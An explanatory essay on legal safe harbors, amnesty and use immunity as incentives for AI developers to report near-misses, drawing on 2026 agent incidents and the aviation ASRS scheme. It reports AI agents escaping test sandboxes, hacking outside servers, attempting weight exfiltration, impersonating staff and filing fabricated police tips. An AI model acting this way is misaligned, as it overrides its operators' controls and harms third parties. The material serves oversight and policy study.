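# Safe harbors, amnesty and use immunity for reporting AI near-misses

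## What an AI near-miss is and why hiding it can pay

Safe harbors, amnesties and immunities are legal promises that spare a person or company some of the consequences of a mishap or offence that it discloses. Governments make these promises when the party at fault holds information that they want and would struggle to get otherwise. They have offered them to pilots, members of price-fixing cartels, polluters, hospitals and software companies. In artificial intelligence, the information concerns near-misses, events in which an AI system came close to causing harm or escaping its controls. The parties that hold it are mostly frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

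A developer that reports a near-miss may face a fine or a lawsuit that it might have avoided by keeping quiet. Legal protection can make developers more willing to report, but how much depends on which consequences it removes and how likely outsiders are to learn of the event anyway.

### Incidents and near-misses

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or breaks through the controls people have set on it. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one.

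The United States has had official wording for both since October 16, 2026. On that day the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) jointly issued ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little human supervision. The agencies write "SI", for super intelligence, where most people write AI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* attributes this to a recent executive order on official vocabulary.

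According to National Law Review (2026), an "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, including unwritten policies. The agencies' examples include unauthorized financial transactions and unauthorized messages to outside parties. An "SI control near-miss" is an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one.

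Suppose a developer is testing an agent on a programming task, and the agent, without being told to, pays for an outside server from a company account. This is an incident. If the agent instead tries to copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) to an outside server and a network filter blocks the connection, the event is a near-miss, because the filter stopped it. An engineer who reads the logs the next morning may be the only person who ever knows about it.

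The border is less clear than the two examples suggest. An agent that tries to copy its weights has arguably already compromised an implicit policy, and in practice the developer decides whether the attempt was "significant". The agencies also count an action as instructed if an adversary caused it, for example by prompt injection (planting commands in text that the agent will read). In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga calls the exclusion of such actions a blind spot. The objection seems right for disclosure, because a developer has much the same reasons to hide a near-miss whether or not an attacker caused it.

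Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposed a different test for systems already in public use. Before release, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable threat. Any later event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, which the developer would have to report to a government agency within 24 hours. If the developer had claimed that its model would not try to copy itself, the blocked transfer would be reportable even though nothing got out. Ortega took the idea of counting near-misses from the American reporting regimes for nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biological research, which include near-misses or precursors of harm among their incidents.

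### What a near-miss reveals, and to whom

A red line is an AI behavior or use that an agreement or law forbids outright, such as an AI system copying itself without permission. If a government learns only of breaches, it won't hear about the first one until a copy is already running somewhere. A report of an earlier, blocked transfer would have shown it that the model attempts the forbidden act under some conditions, and that only one filter stopped it. Another developer with a similar model and a worse filter would want to know that too. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies ask operators to pay particular attention to channels through which an agent could copy weights.

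Lesser events can also resemble worse ones from start to finish. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that the July 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. It lacked two main escalations: the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome, and they had no ambition to take over fully. The attack went well beyond a near-miss, and the missing escalations are a large part of what anyone would want to predict. Still, if lesser and worse events share their early steps, a report of an attempt that failed at the second step provides information about the later steps.

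Outsiders seldom get that information on their own. A near-miss has no victim to complain, the evidence is in the developer's logs, and the public often cannot use the systems most likely to produce it. CISA's October guidance is aimed particularly at agents that have reduced safeguards and have not yet been deployed. Even events that reach other people's computers can take months to surface. The Mitiga executive counts 72 days before anyone noticed a fabricated tip that an Anthropic model had sent to the Philadelphia police, 84 days before OpenAI notified Australia of a breach, and about four months before Google confirmed a breach by its Gemini model. He also compares the roughly 30 accounts that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026 with his own tally of more than 80 events. His tally is one vendor's estimate, based on lab reports and documented instances, so neither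 number includes events that left no trace outside a company's own records.

### What a report costs the developer

Fines are the most obvious cost of reporting. Many near-misses will have a rule breach behind them, and reporting the near-miss helps the regulator find the breach.

Lawsuits may cost more. A near-miss injures nobody, but investors or customers could claim that the developer misled them about its safety. Lawyers writing in National Law Review expect the voluntary practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. They also expect the new definitions to shape what plaintiffs ask for in discovery, when each side must hand over documents. The practices also call for developers to preserve model weights, logs and reasoning traces. Investigators need those records, and a plaintiff would too. The agencies wrote nothing about privilege, the rules that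 let a party withhold certain communications from a court.

Reporting a near-miss can also bring publicity, which may frighten off customers, and it can help rivals. A useful report explains what the agent did, why, and which control stopped it, so a competitor could learn from it how the developer trains and contains its models. The competitor also gets the safety lesson for free, which benefits everyone else but not the developer that paid for it.

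Finally, reporting can stall a project. The agencies advise operators to pause similar agents after an incident and to restart them only after verifying containment. This advice applies whether or not anyone files a report, but a developer that has told the government will find it harder to skip the pause. For a company racing to release a model, a delay of a few weeks could do more harm than the fine, and waiving penalties would not prevent the delay.

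### What each protection removes

Legislators can reduce these deterrents to reporting through several legal protections, whose names writers often use loosely. A single example best shows how they differ. Suppose that on the night of the blocked transfer, the developer had also left a legally required monitor switched off. The developer reports both events to a regulator, and an investor is considering a lawsuit.

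| Device | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harbor | The liability that the rule names, if the developer meets the rule's conditions (say, a report within three days and a repaired monitor) | Liability that the rule does not name, and all liability if the developer misses a condition |
| Amnesty | Punishment for the past breach, often only if the developer discloses it within a set period | Punishment for the next breach; the investor's lawsuit |
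| Leniency | Part or all of the penalty, in return for confession and cooperation | Any remaining part of the penalty; the investor's lawsuit |
| Transactional immunity | Any penalty for that night's event, even if an employee later hands over separate proof | The investor's lawsuit; penalties for other events |
| Use immunity | The report itself as evidence against the developer | A penalty that rests on other evidence, including logs that the regulator demands after reading the report |
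| Derivative-use immunity | The report, and also the logs and testimony that the regulator finds by following it up | A penalty that rests on evidence from an independent source, such as the employee |
| Confidentiality | Publication, and with it some of the bad press and the help to rivals | The penalty; the regulator may use the report to impose it |

Plain use immunity protects a developer much less than derivative-use immunity does. In this event, the logs prove everything that the report does, so a regulator barred only from quoting the report could request the logs and fine the developer based on them. Under derivative-use immunity, the dispute would be about whether the regulator would have got the logs without the report.

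These devices can be combined. A statute can create a safe harbor that grants use immunity, and it can extend the bar on evidence to private lawsuits as well as the regulator's own case. The devices can also differ in whom they protect. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends safe harbors for third-party evaluators, which would protect outsiders who test a model without changing the developer's liability. Just culture is the principle that honest mistakes should go unpunished, but recklessness, deliberate breach and concealment should not. It is a way of deciding who deserves protection and can be used with any device in the table.

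### When silence is cheaper

The developer's choice comes down to one comparison. Write *C* for the total cost of reporting, *p* for the chance that somebody discovers an event the developer has hidden, and *L* for the total loss if that happens. The developer reports when

*C* < *p* × *L*.

As an illustration, suppose a developer that hides a near-miss has a 20% chance of being found out, which would cost it $20 million. Hiding it then costs $4 million on average. Reporting it without protection would cost $6 million, made up of a $3 million penalty, $2 million in lawsuits and $1 million in lost business from bad publicity.

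| Situation | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | $3m + $2m + $1m = $6m | 20% × $20m = $4m | Hide |
| Regulator waives the penalty | $2m + $1m = $3m | $4m | Report |
| Regulator waives the penalty, but lawsuits cost $4m | $4m + $1m = $5m | $4m | Hide |
| No waiver, lawsuits at $2m, detection at 35% | $6m | 35% × $20m = $7m | Report |

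In the third row, the regulator has conceded everything it can, and the developer still stays silent. Only a measure that limits the lawsuits would help, such as a bar on using the report in court, and it would have to bring their cost below $3 million. Halting a project can also cancel out the benefit of a waiver. If delay adds $1.5 million to the second row, reporting costs $4.5 million, which is more than hiding.

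Forgiveness is also unnecessary in the last row, because discovery is more likely. When reporting costs $6 million, the break-even chance of discovery is 30%. Anything that raises the chance above that, such as audits or protected whistleblowers, makes the developer report even if the cost of reporting isn't reduced. A government can instead raise *L* by punishing concealment separately, as hit-and-run laws do for drivers. At a 20% chance of discovery, *L* would have to exceed $30 million.

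Among other simplifications, the model treats the company as one decision-maker, although the engineer who read the logs and the executive who would sign the report face different personal risks. It also depends on the developer's own estimate of *p*, which outsiders cannot observe.

### Charging the reporter the expected penalty

The standard answer to how much a government should forgive comes from *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994). In its model, people choose whether to commit a harmful act, and the benefit they would gain differs from person to person. An authority examines a fraction *p* of the population, at a cost *c* per examination, and makes each offender it finds pay a sanction *s*. An offender therefore expects to pay *ps*, so people commit the act when their benefit is at least *ps*.

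The authority now offers to let anyone who confesses pay a smaller sum *r* for certain and avoid examination. Offenders accept if *r* is no greater than *ps*. If *r* equals *ps*, every offender confesses, and the expected penalty for the act stays the same, so the same people commit it and deterrence is unchanged. But the authority no longer spends money examining people who have already confessed. With 1,000 firms, 100 offenders and a 20% examination rate, it would carry out 180 examinations instead of 200.

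The proof needs some strong assumptions:

- Offenders know the odds and care only about average cost.
- An examination always uncovers the truth.
- Fines cost society nothing to impose.
- The authority knows *p* and decides everything that a confessor pays.

Kaplow and Shavell relax several of these assumptions. If people dislike risk, the case for self-reporting gets stronger, because a certain payment replaces a gamble. If examinations sometimes miss a guilty party, the charge for reporting has to fall in proportion. If they miss half of the near-misses they cover, the 20% chance in the example becomes 10% and the expected cost of hiding falls to $2 million, so a waiver that leaves $3 million of other costs no longer makes reporting worthwhile. Administrative costs weaken the case for self-reporting. The authority must process a payment from everyone who reports, including those it would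 never have caught. If each payment costs *d* to collect, self-reporting saves money only when *pc* exceeds (1 − *p*)*d*. At a 20% examination rate, an examination has to cost more than four times as much as processing a payment. Reconstructing what an agent did over a long training run probably costs that much. Examining a trivial event may not, and in the version of the model with many kinds of act, it may be best not to ask for reports below some threshold of harm.

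The last assumption on the list causes the most trouble for AI. In the first row of the worked example, the developer expects to lose $4 million by hiding, so it will report only if reporting costs no more than that in total. Lawsuits and publicity already cost $3 million, which leaves room for a penalty of up to $1 million. The regulator therefore needs to forgive only $2 million of its $3 million penalty. In the third row, lawsuits and publicity cost $5 million, and even waiving the whole penalty would not be enough. The regulator would have to pay the developer to report, which Kaplow and Shavell rule out in their main model as contrary to actual practice.

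The economist Arun Malik, whose 1993 article on self-reporting appeared independently of Kaplow and Shavell's, studied pollution that occurs partly by chance, where a firm takes precautions but a discharge may still happen. AI near-misses are more like this than like deliberate offences. Kaplow and Shavell show that their own result still holds in this case, with firms reporting the discharge when it occurs. Malik emphasised that a regulator can audit less often under self-reporting but may have to punish more often, so the scheme may not save money where punishment is expensive.

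Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, also counted the value of cleaning up. A firm that hides a spill pays for the clean-up only if the authority catches it, while self-reporting gets the damage repaired sooner. For near-misses, early repair is arguably the main benefit, because fixing a weak control at this developer and at others before an agent gets through it is worth much more than the money a government saves on examinations. A government that counts that benefit has a reason to charge reporters somewhat less than the expected penalty and accept some loss of deterrence in exchange.

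### Whether forgiveness breeds carelessness

Critics of leniency worry about that loss. If a developer can escape penalties by reporting a near-miss, it has less reason to prevent one, and the regulator may receive more reports because more near-misses are happening.

The worked example shows that they are right if the regulator forgives too much of the penalty. Before any waiver, the developer hides its near-misses and expects each one to cost $4 million. With the full waiver, it reports them and pays $3 million each, a quarter less. A developer that weighs safety spending against that cost will spend less on safety. If the regulator cuts the penalty only to $1 million, each near-miss still costs $4 million and the incentive to take care is unchanged.

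Research on corporate offences such as securities fraud and foreign bribery suggests the same pattern. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Self-Reporting Schemes Deter Corporate Crime?*, the probability of a crime first falls as the law reduces the punishment for companies that report themselves, then rises as the reductions grow. Those offences are mostly deliberate, so the finding applies only loosely to accidents in a test environment. Developers also have reason to be careful even if penalties are waived, because the weak control that caused a near-miss could next time cause an incident with real victims.

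Finding the right discount is harder. Feess and Walzl, in *Heterogenity and Optimal Sef-Reporting*, study offenders who learn something about their own chance of being caught after the act and only then decide whether to come forward. After a near-miss, a developer knows whether the agent touched anyone else's server and how many employees have seen the logs. The regulator knows neither and has to set the discount in advance. A developer with a 5% chance of exposure would report only if the total cost of doing so was under $1 million, while one with a 50% chance would report at anything below $10 million. A discount large enough to persuade the first would therefore let the second pay less than $1 million for a near-miss. Feess and Walzl conclude that the best discount shrinks as offenders' chances of being caught become more varied, at least when those chances are spread evenly. For other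 distributions, they find effects in both directions.

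## The 2026 AI agent incidents and what disclosure cost

Between July and November 2026 the public learned of dozens of cases in which AI agents acted on other people's computer systems without permission. Some developers disclosed events themselves, while others confirmed them only after someone else had found them. The cases offer some evidence on how likely outsiders are to discover an event and what happens to a developer that reports one, the two factors that determine whether a developer benefits from hiding it.

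Almost all of these events were incidents rather than near-misses, because the agents had already got past some control. Several did no damage, though, and would probably have stayed secret if the developer had not disclosed them, so they are the closest available substitute for reported near-misses.

### OpenAI

The most serious case began when agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks started exchanging messages on an unauthorized board. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, counted roughly 1,200 agents and over 70,000 messages and files there between July 8 and July 13. OpenAI had not given the agents internet access or a way to talk to one another. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they obtained both by exploiting the company's research infrastructure, then broke into several servers belonging to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

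Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16. OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and said so publicly by the end of the month. Because the attack was already public, OpenAI had little left to keep secret. It also gave three outside investigators a total of six days at its offices. Two were from METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and one was from Redwood. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI cut nothing that mattered to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

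OpenAI took much longer to disclose a break-in at an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent got into the portal in June, and OpenAI learned of it in August. OpenAI told the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the break-in, and apologized the same month. Organizations typically keep system logs for 90 days, according to TechRadar. If Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, follows that practice, it had less than a week after being told before the evidence began to disappear. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) describes the breach as the first known case of an AI agent exploiting a government website.

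Outsiders uncovered many of OpenAI's other incidents. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on a little-used German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Its best guess is that OpenAI employees noticed the activity and stopped it about a day later, which would mean that the company knew before the public did. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, six independent investigators then led Reuters to ten more websites. The Wikimedia Foundation searched its own projects and found traces of agent activity there, according to a statement quoted in Willison (2026).

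Attribution is harder when the evidence comes from outside the developer. The research lab Transluce reported that AI agents had tried and failed to hack Canada's national archive in May and June (Constantin, *AI agents made failed hacking attempts on Canada’s national archive*, October 1, 2026). The methods resembled ones that observers had earlier traced to OpenAI. But Transluce could not confidently tie these attempts to the company (444, *Egy AI-ágens most egy kanadai és egy amerikai kormányzati oldalt akart feltörni*, 2026). OpenAI said it was looking into the findings and had given Canadian officials a preliminary briefing.

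By the end of September, OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties and published anonymized summaries of what its agents had done. In *What Also Happened*, the blogger thezvi accuses the company of dragging out its disclosures and releasing them on Friday afternoons, when few people read the news. He also grants that OpenAI had more cases than it could sort through and had become much more responsible in handling them internally.

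### Anthropic and Google

On July 30 Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three outside organizations during tests. The Turkish news agency Anadolu, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), dates the earliest of those tests to April. The models' instructions described an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the internet. Anthropic found the breaches by searching 141,000 transcripts. It used an AI agent to search them so that it could publish quickly, and the agent missed a fourth breach, from January. Anthropic came across that one in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and disclosed it on September 9.

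Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during an evaluation run by the security firm Irregular. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests, and Google kept it quiet* (2026) credits the Wall Street Journal with the first report. *Google confirms Gemini hacked into three companies during cybersecurity test months ago* (Schoon, September 19, 2026) notes that Google confirmed the breaches only after the newspaper had investigated them.

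Anthropic's October disclosures involved much smaller events. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one in which a model had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. In May and August it filed 20 visa applications, all incomplete, and the department processed none of them.

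In the other incident, a model was running a test on randomly selected websites. On July 18 it submitted a fabricated tip to a Philadelphia police site that collects information on unsolved murders, and the police treated it as spam. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7.

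Both events became public on October 9. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that the police put out a press release that morning. The New York Times reported the visa applications. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) appeared the same day and did not name the affected organizations, partly at their request.

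Each delay combines the time a developer took to notice an event with the time it then took to tell anyone. The table gives a range where only the month is known.

| Event | Event to developer's discovery | Discovery to disclosure | Who brought it to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 7 to 9 days | At most 11 days | Hugging Face | US Senate inquiry |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 6 to 11 weeks | 10 to 40 days | OpenAI | Apology; Australian parliamentary inquiry |
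| Anthropic, three organizations | Up to 4 months | Published July 30 | Anthropic | Suspicion of a marketing stunt |
| Anthropic, January breach | About 7 months | 9 to 39 days | Anthropic | Admission that its first search was incomplete |
| Google, three companies | – | About 4 months from event to confirmation | The Wall Street Journal | Google's confirmation |
| Anthropic, visa applications | A few weeks to 5 months | Under 3 weeks | Anthropic | White House demand for immediate disclosure |
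| Anthropic, false murder tip | 72 days | 9 days | Anthropic told the police, who told the public | Police rebuke; the same White House demand |

### What followed

Investigators concentrated on OpenAI. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed the company as part of an investigation into incidents involving it and its models. A subpoena forces a company to hand over internal records, which could later support a penalty. ITWeb quotes Bonta as saying that developers who fail to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks "can and should be held legally accountable". He also joined more than 20 other state attorneys general in asking Congress to regulate large AI models. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026), and the Medicare breach led to a parliamentary inquiry in Australia.

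The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (Axios, 2026) reports that the investigation was under way before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The order of events therefore does not support the view that the FTC is investigating developers because they disclosed incidents, although an official confirmed the investigation to Reuters on September 30, after months of disclosures.

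Anthropic's October report is a better test, because nobody outside the company seems to have known what had happened. The State Department had received some incomplete forms and the police had received spam. Without the report, neither would probably have traced them to an AI model. Yet the police called the delay "unacceptable". NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* quotes a statement from the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, which described the events as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems" and told developers that disclosure was not optional.

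There may also be legal exposure. Geo News points out that knowingly giving the police false information is a misdemeanor in Pennsylvania. The statute refers to "a person" who knows that the information is false, which would be hard to apply to a company whose model wrote the tip unprompted. Still, a developer's lawyers would have to consider the risk before approving a report, but not if the company stayed silent.

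The disclosures also came with a slowdown. Anthropic switched off internet access for Claude in all internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring caught such behavior.

There is little sign that disclosure did commercial damage. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in late October, less than three weeks after its report. The planned listing may have been a reason to publish, since investors who buy shares and later learn of a concealed incident have grounds to sue. But openness did not earn Anthropic much goodwill either. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* refers back to coverage with a headline about whether the July breaches were a "real worry or marketing".

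### Whether speed helped

Companies that disclosed promptly did not clearly fare better than those that disclosed late. OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face attack within days of tracing it and still faced a Senate inquiry. Google said nothing publicly for about four months, until a newspaper forced it to, and neither the California subpoena nor the Senate inquiry targeted Google. A cynical executive could conclude that delaying disclosure is safe.

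That conclusion would be premature, mainly because the events differed widely in severity. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack was the worst it had found, and the attack would have drawn investigators however quickly the company disclosed it. OpenAI also had many more known events than Google, including one involving a government's health portal. With three developers and a handful of cases, nobody can separate the effect of speed from the effects of harm, repetition and the victim's identity. The inquiries may also take years to produce penalties, and concealment could still count against a company then.

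The Philadelphia case shows a problem with how outsiders judge delay. The police objected to a two-month delay "in detecting and reporting" the tip. They heard of it after 81 days, but Anthropic did not know about it for the first 72 and took nine more to tell them, so the criticism was mostly of slow detection. Such criticism usefully gives a company a reason to monitor its agents better. But it can also discourage a company from searching its old transcripts, because one that never searched would have had no late report to be criticized for. A protection that depends on prompt reporting would avoid this problem if the reporting deadline ran from discovery and companies had a separate duty to search for incidents.

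The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had much less to fear from disclosure. In late July, agents it was evaluating took unauthorized actions against real people. AISI identified 19 such cases in 10 of 122 test runs, most of them from a single agent. No real-world harm resulted. AISI detected the problem on July 28, published an incident report within weeks, and in October published an analysis of why the model behaved as it did (AISI, 2026). The institute has no shareholders who could sue it and no competitors who could benefit, so its openness fits the idea that parties report sooner when they risk little by doing so. But it is also a public body whose job is to study such behavior, which might explain its openness just as well.

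The cases are even weaker evidence of the chance of discovery, because nobody can count the events that stayed hidden. thezvi cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were together examining tens of thousands of security incidents. Many of these may be trivial, but the events with a public account are a tiny share of them. Discovery does seem likely where agents leave traces on systems outside the developer's control, since Hugging Face, Transluce and the wiki researchers all worked from such traces. A near-miss inside the developer's own network leaves no such traces, so outsiders are less likely to discover one than any of the incidents in the table.

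If that is right, a developer that weighed only fines and lawsuits against the risk of exposure would not have reported the visa forms or the murder tip. Anthropic says it reported them for the sake of transparency. It may also have feared that an employee would leak them, or judged that after the summer's events, concealing a case would do far more damage than disclosing it. Developers that care less about their reputation for safety might choose not to report.

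### When the other party can publish

In November two small organizations, Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI, published accounts of a harmless event that no regulator had required them to report. Trajectory Labs is a company that tests AI models. Epoch AI is a research organization that tracks AI progress and runs FrontierMath, a set of difficult math problems used to compare models.

On October 20 Trajectory asked about 40 agents to find the official answers to FrontierMath problems that did not exist, and told them never to give up. The agents searched Epoch's live website for administrator credentials and test records, and some of them posed as Epoch employees. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, Epoch noticed the traffic and opened a channel for the agents to write to its staff. The agents sent 487 messages in three hours. Trajectory learned what had happened by reading the agents' transcripts,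 and told Epoch the next morning.

The two organizations moved the tests to a copy of the website. On October 23 some agents recognized the copy and returned to the real site. Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that Epoch then agreed to further tests with internet access, which began on October 26, and that Trajectory suspended all its testing on November 2. Trajectory identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch did not verify this independently.

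Epoch AI and Trajectory both published accounts on November 13. Epoch's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that the agents accessed no private data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*, Trajectory admitted that it had run the first tests without Epoch's permission and that oversight had lapsed while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch proposed that evaluators obtain consent before a test, monitor it while it runs and report fully afterwards.

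Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, attributes this candor to "the certainty that the other party would publish". This explanation is plausible for Trajectory. Epoch had its own records of the agents' activity, so exposure was almost certain, and Trajectory could only choose whether to describe its mistakes itself or let Epoch describe them. Epoch was under less pressure because it was the victim and had little to hide. The two had also been working together for more than three weeks and may have agreed on a publication date.

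Neely concedes that two reports are limited evidence and that both organizations had reputational reasons to be open. Their business is studying AI systems, so a frank account of a failed test can bring them attention and even clients, while a frontier developer with a model to sell has more to lose from disclosure.

A near-miss also usually involves no outside party in Epoch's position, because outsiders can't publish an account of it without access to the developer's logs. METR's investigators had such access at OpenAI for six days. At Anthropic, preparing transcripts for METR was enough to reveal the January breach that the company's own search had missed.

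## Aviation: waived penalties and just culture

Since 1975, American pilots have had legal protection when reporting their own mistakes to the government. The arrangement was a response to a crash that an earlier near-miss had foreshadowed.

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance while flying through cloud toward Dulles Airport, outside Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach, narrowly missed the mountain and discovered the error only after landing. According to NASA's *ASRS*, the United pilots told their company's new internal reporting program, and United warned all its pilots. Nobody had a way to pass the warning on to other airlines.

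The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded in spring 1975 with its own reporting program. The agency promised not to use reports against the people who filed them, and it waived some penalties. Reynard recalls in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that people in aviation still had misgivings about giving sensitive information to the agency that could punish them. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does research and has no power to penalize pilots, to collect the reports. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on April 15, 1976, and Reynard later directed it.

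### How NASA handles a report

Anyone involved in aviation can file. The system covers what the industry calls incidents, which are mostly events short of an accident and so include near-misses. Reynard's account and the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describe the main steps:

1. The reporter writes an account on a form that has a separate identification strip for a name and contact details.
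2. NASA screens the report for accidents and crimes. It forwards accident reports to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, and crime reports to the Justice Department, with the names still attached. The FAA receives both kinds.
3. Specialists in flying or air traffic control read the remaining reports and may telephone a reporter to ask for more detail.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the reporter, without keeping a copy.
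5. Staff delete the names of people and companies, along with anything else that could identify them.
6. Analysts record what contributed to the event and what stopped it from becoming an accident, then add the report to a database. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

NASA can telephone reporters because it knows their identities for a short time, which a fully anonymous form would not allow. Once NASA has returned the identification strip, it no longer has a name to leak or hand over. It also bars its analysts from ongoing employment with the FAA or an airline. The FAA says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

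Because of this secrecy, analysts are not allowed to contact other people to confirm or refute a report, so the database contains what reporters believe happened.

### The ten-day waiver

Reporters get two protections. The first is a federal regulation, adopted in 1979, that bars the FAA from using a report, or information derived from it, in any enforcement action, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. This derivative-use immunity binds only the FAA, so it doesn't keep reports out of private lawsuits, as evidence rules do for some hospital reports. But a plaintiff would struggle to trace an anonymous report to its author.

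The FAA can still act on what it learns elsewhere, for example from a controller who saw the aircraft at the wrong altitude. A second protection, the waiver, covers this situation. The FAA will neither fine the pilot nor suspend the pilot's license if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot lacked qualification or competence.
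- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of aviation law during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

The stamped strip is the pilot's proof of filing, and the pilot can keep it in a drawer and produce it only if the FAA opens a case. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, written by a lawyer at the pilots' association, adds that the waiver remains available even if the FAA learned of the violation first. Filing takes little effort and can spare a pilot a penalty, so it is worthwhile after almost any mistake.

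The waiver removes the penalty, but the FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule and put the finding on the pilot's record. The finding also makes the pilot ineligible for another waiver for the next five years, which limits how much the scheme can encourage carelessness.

Pilots can't always tell in advance whether they qualify for the waiver. The law firm Shackelford describes a case in which the NTSB, which hears pilots' appeals, upheld a finding that a pilot's conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent, so the pilot did not qualify.

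The FAA narrowed the original waiver in 1979 after a dispute over whether it should exist at all. Reynard believes that keeping the broader version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting program. He also thinks that a system like ASRS could conceivably succeed without a waiver but not without use immunity. This is an experienced administrator's judgment, and it is untested because ASRS has offered both protections from the start.

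### Schemes for airlines and their staff

The FAA has a separate program for companies. Under the *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2009), an airline that discovers its own violation must tell the FAA immediately, normally within 24 hours, and before the agency learns of it from another source. The violation must be inadvertent and must not cast doubt on the airline's qualification to operate. The airline must also stop the violation at once and propose a "comprehensive fix" that satisfies its FAA inspector. The fix must include a later audit of whether it worked.

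In return, the FAA would send the airline a letter of correction under the 2009 rules instead of fining it. Since October 2015, the FAA hasn't required even that kind of administrative action. It also protects the records from public release. The deadline starts when the airline discovers the violation, so violations found long afterward in an internal search can still qualify, but the airline has to estimate how long the problem went unnoticed.

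The qualification condition lets the FAA refuse to waive a penalty if an inspector doubts the company's fitness, even after the company has disclosed a violation. AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure* calls the condition the agency's "ace in the hole". A regulator needs some such power over an airline that is unsafe to fly, but a vaguer condition makes it harder for a company's lawyers to rely on the promised waiver.

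Employees can report through their own airline under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). Each report goes to a committee made up of a company manager, an FAA inspector and, where there is one, a representative of the employees or their union. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) requires the committee members to agree on whether to accept the report and what should happen next. If they cannot agree about an apparent violation, the FAA inspector decides whether to accept the report.

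The FAA takes no action over an accepted report, so an employee can avoid the finding of violation that an ASRS waiver leaves in place. The employee may have to retrain, and if they don't complete the corrective action, the committee excludes the report and the FAA can investigate. The program does not cover crime, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol or intentional falsification, which the FAA calls "the Big Five". When a report implicates a colleague who hasn't filed one, the committee can invite them to file. A colleague who does so gets the same consideration, but one who misses the deadline faces referral to the FAA.

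ASAP treats events differently if nobody would know about them without the report. WYVERN's *ASAP Client Guide* (2026) defines a report as "sole-source" when all the evidence depends on it. *Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP)* quotes FAA guidance that timeliness does not matter for these reports. This makes sense, because a late report of an otherwise unknown event still tells the FAA something new. Where other evidence exists, an employee may be reporting late only because they expect to be caught.

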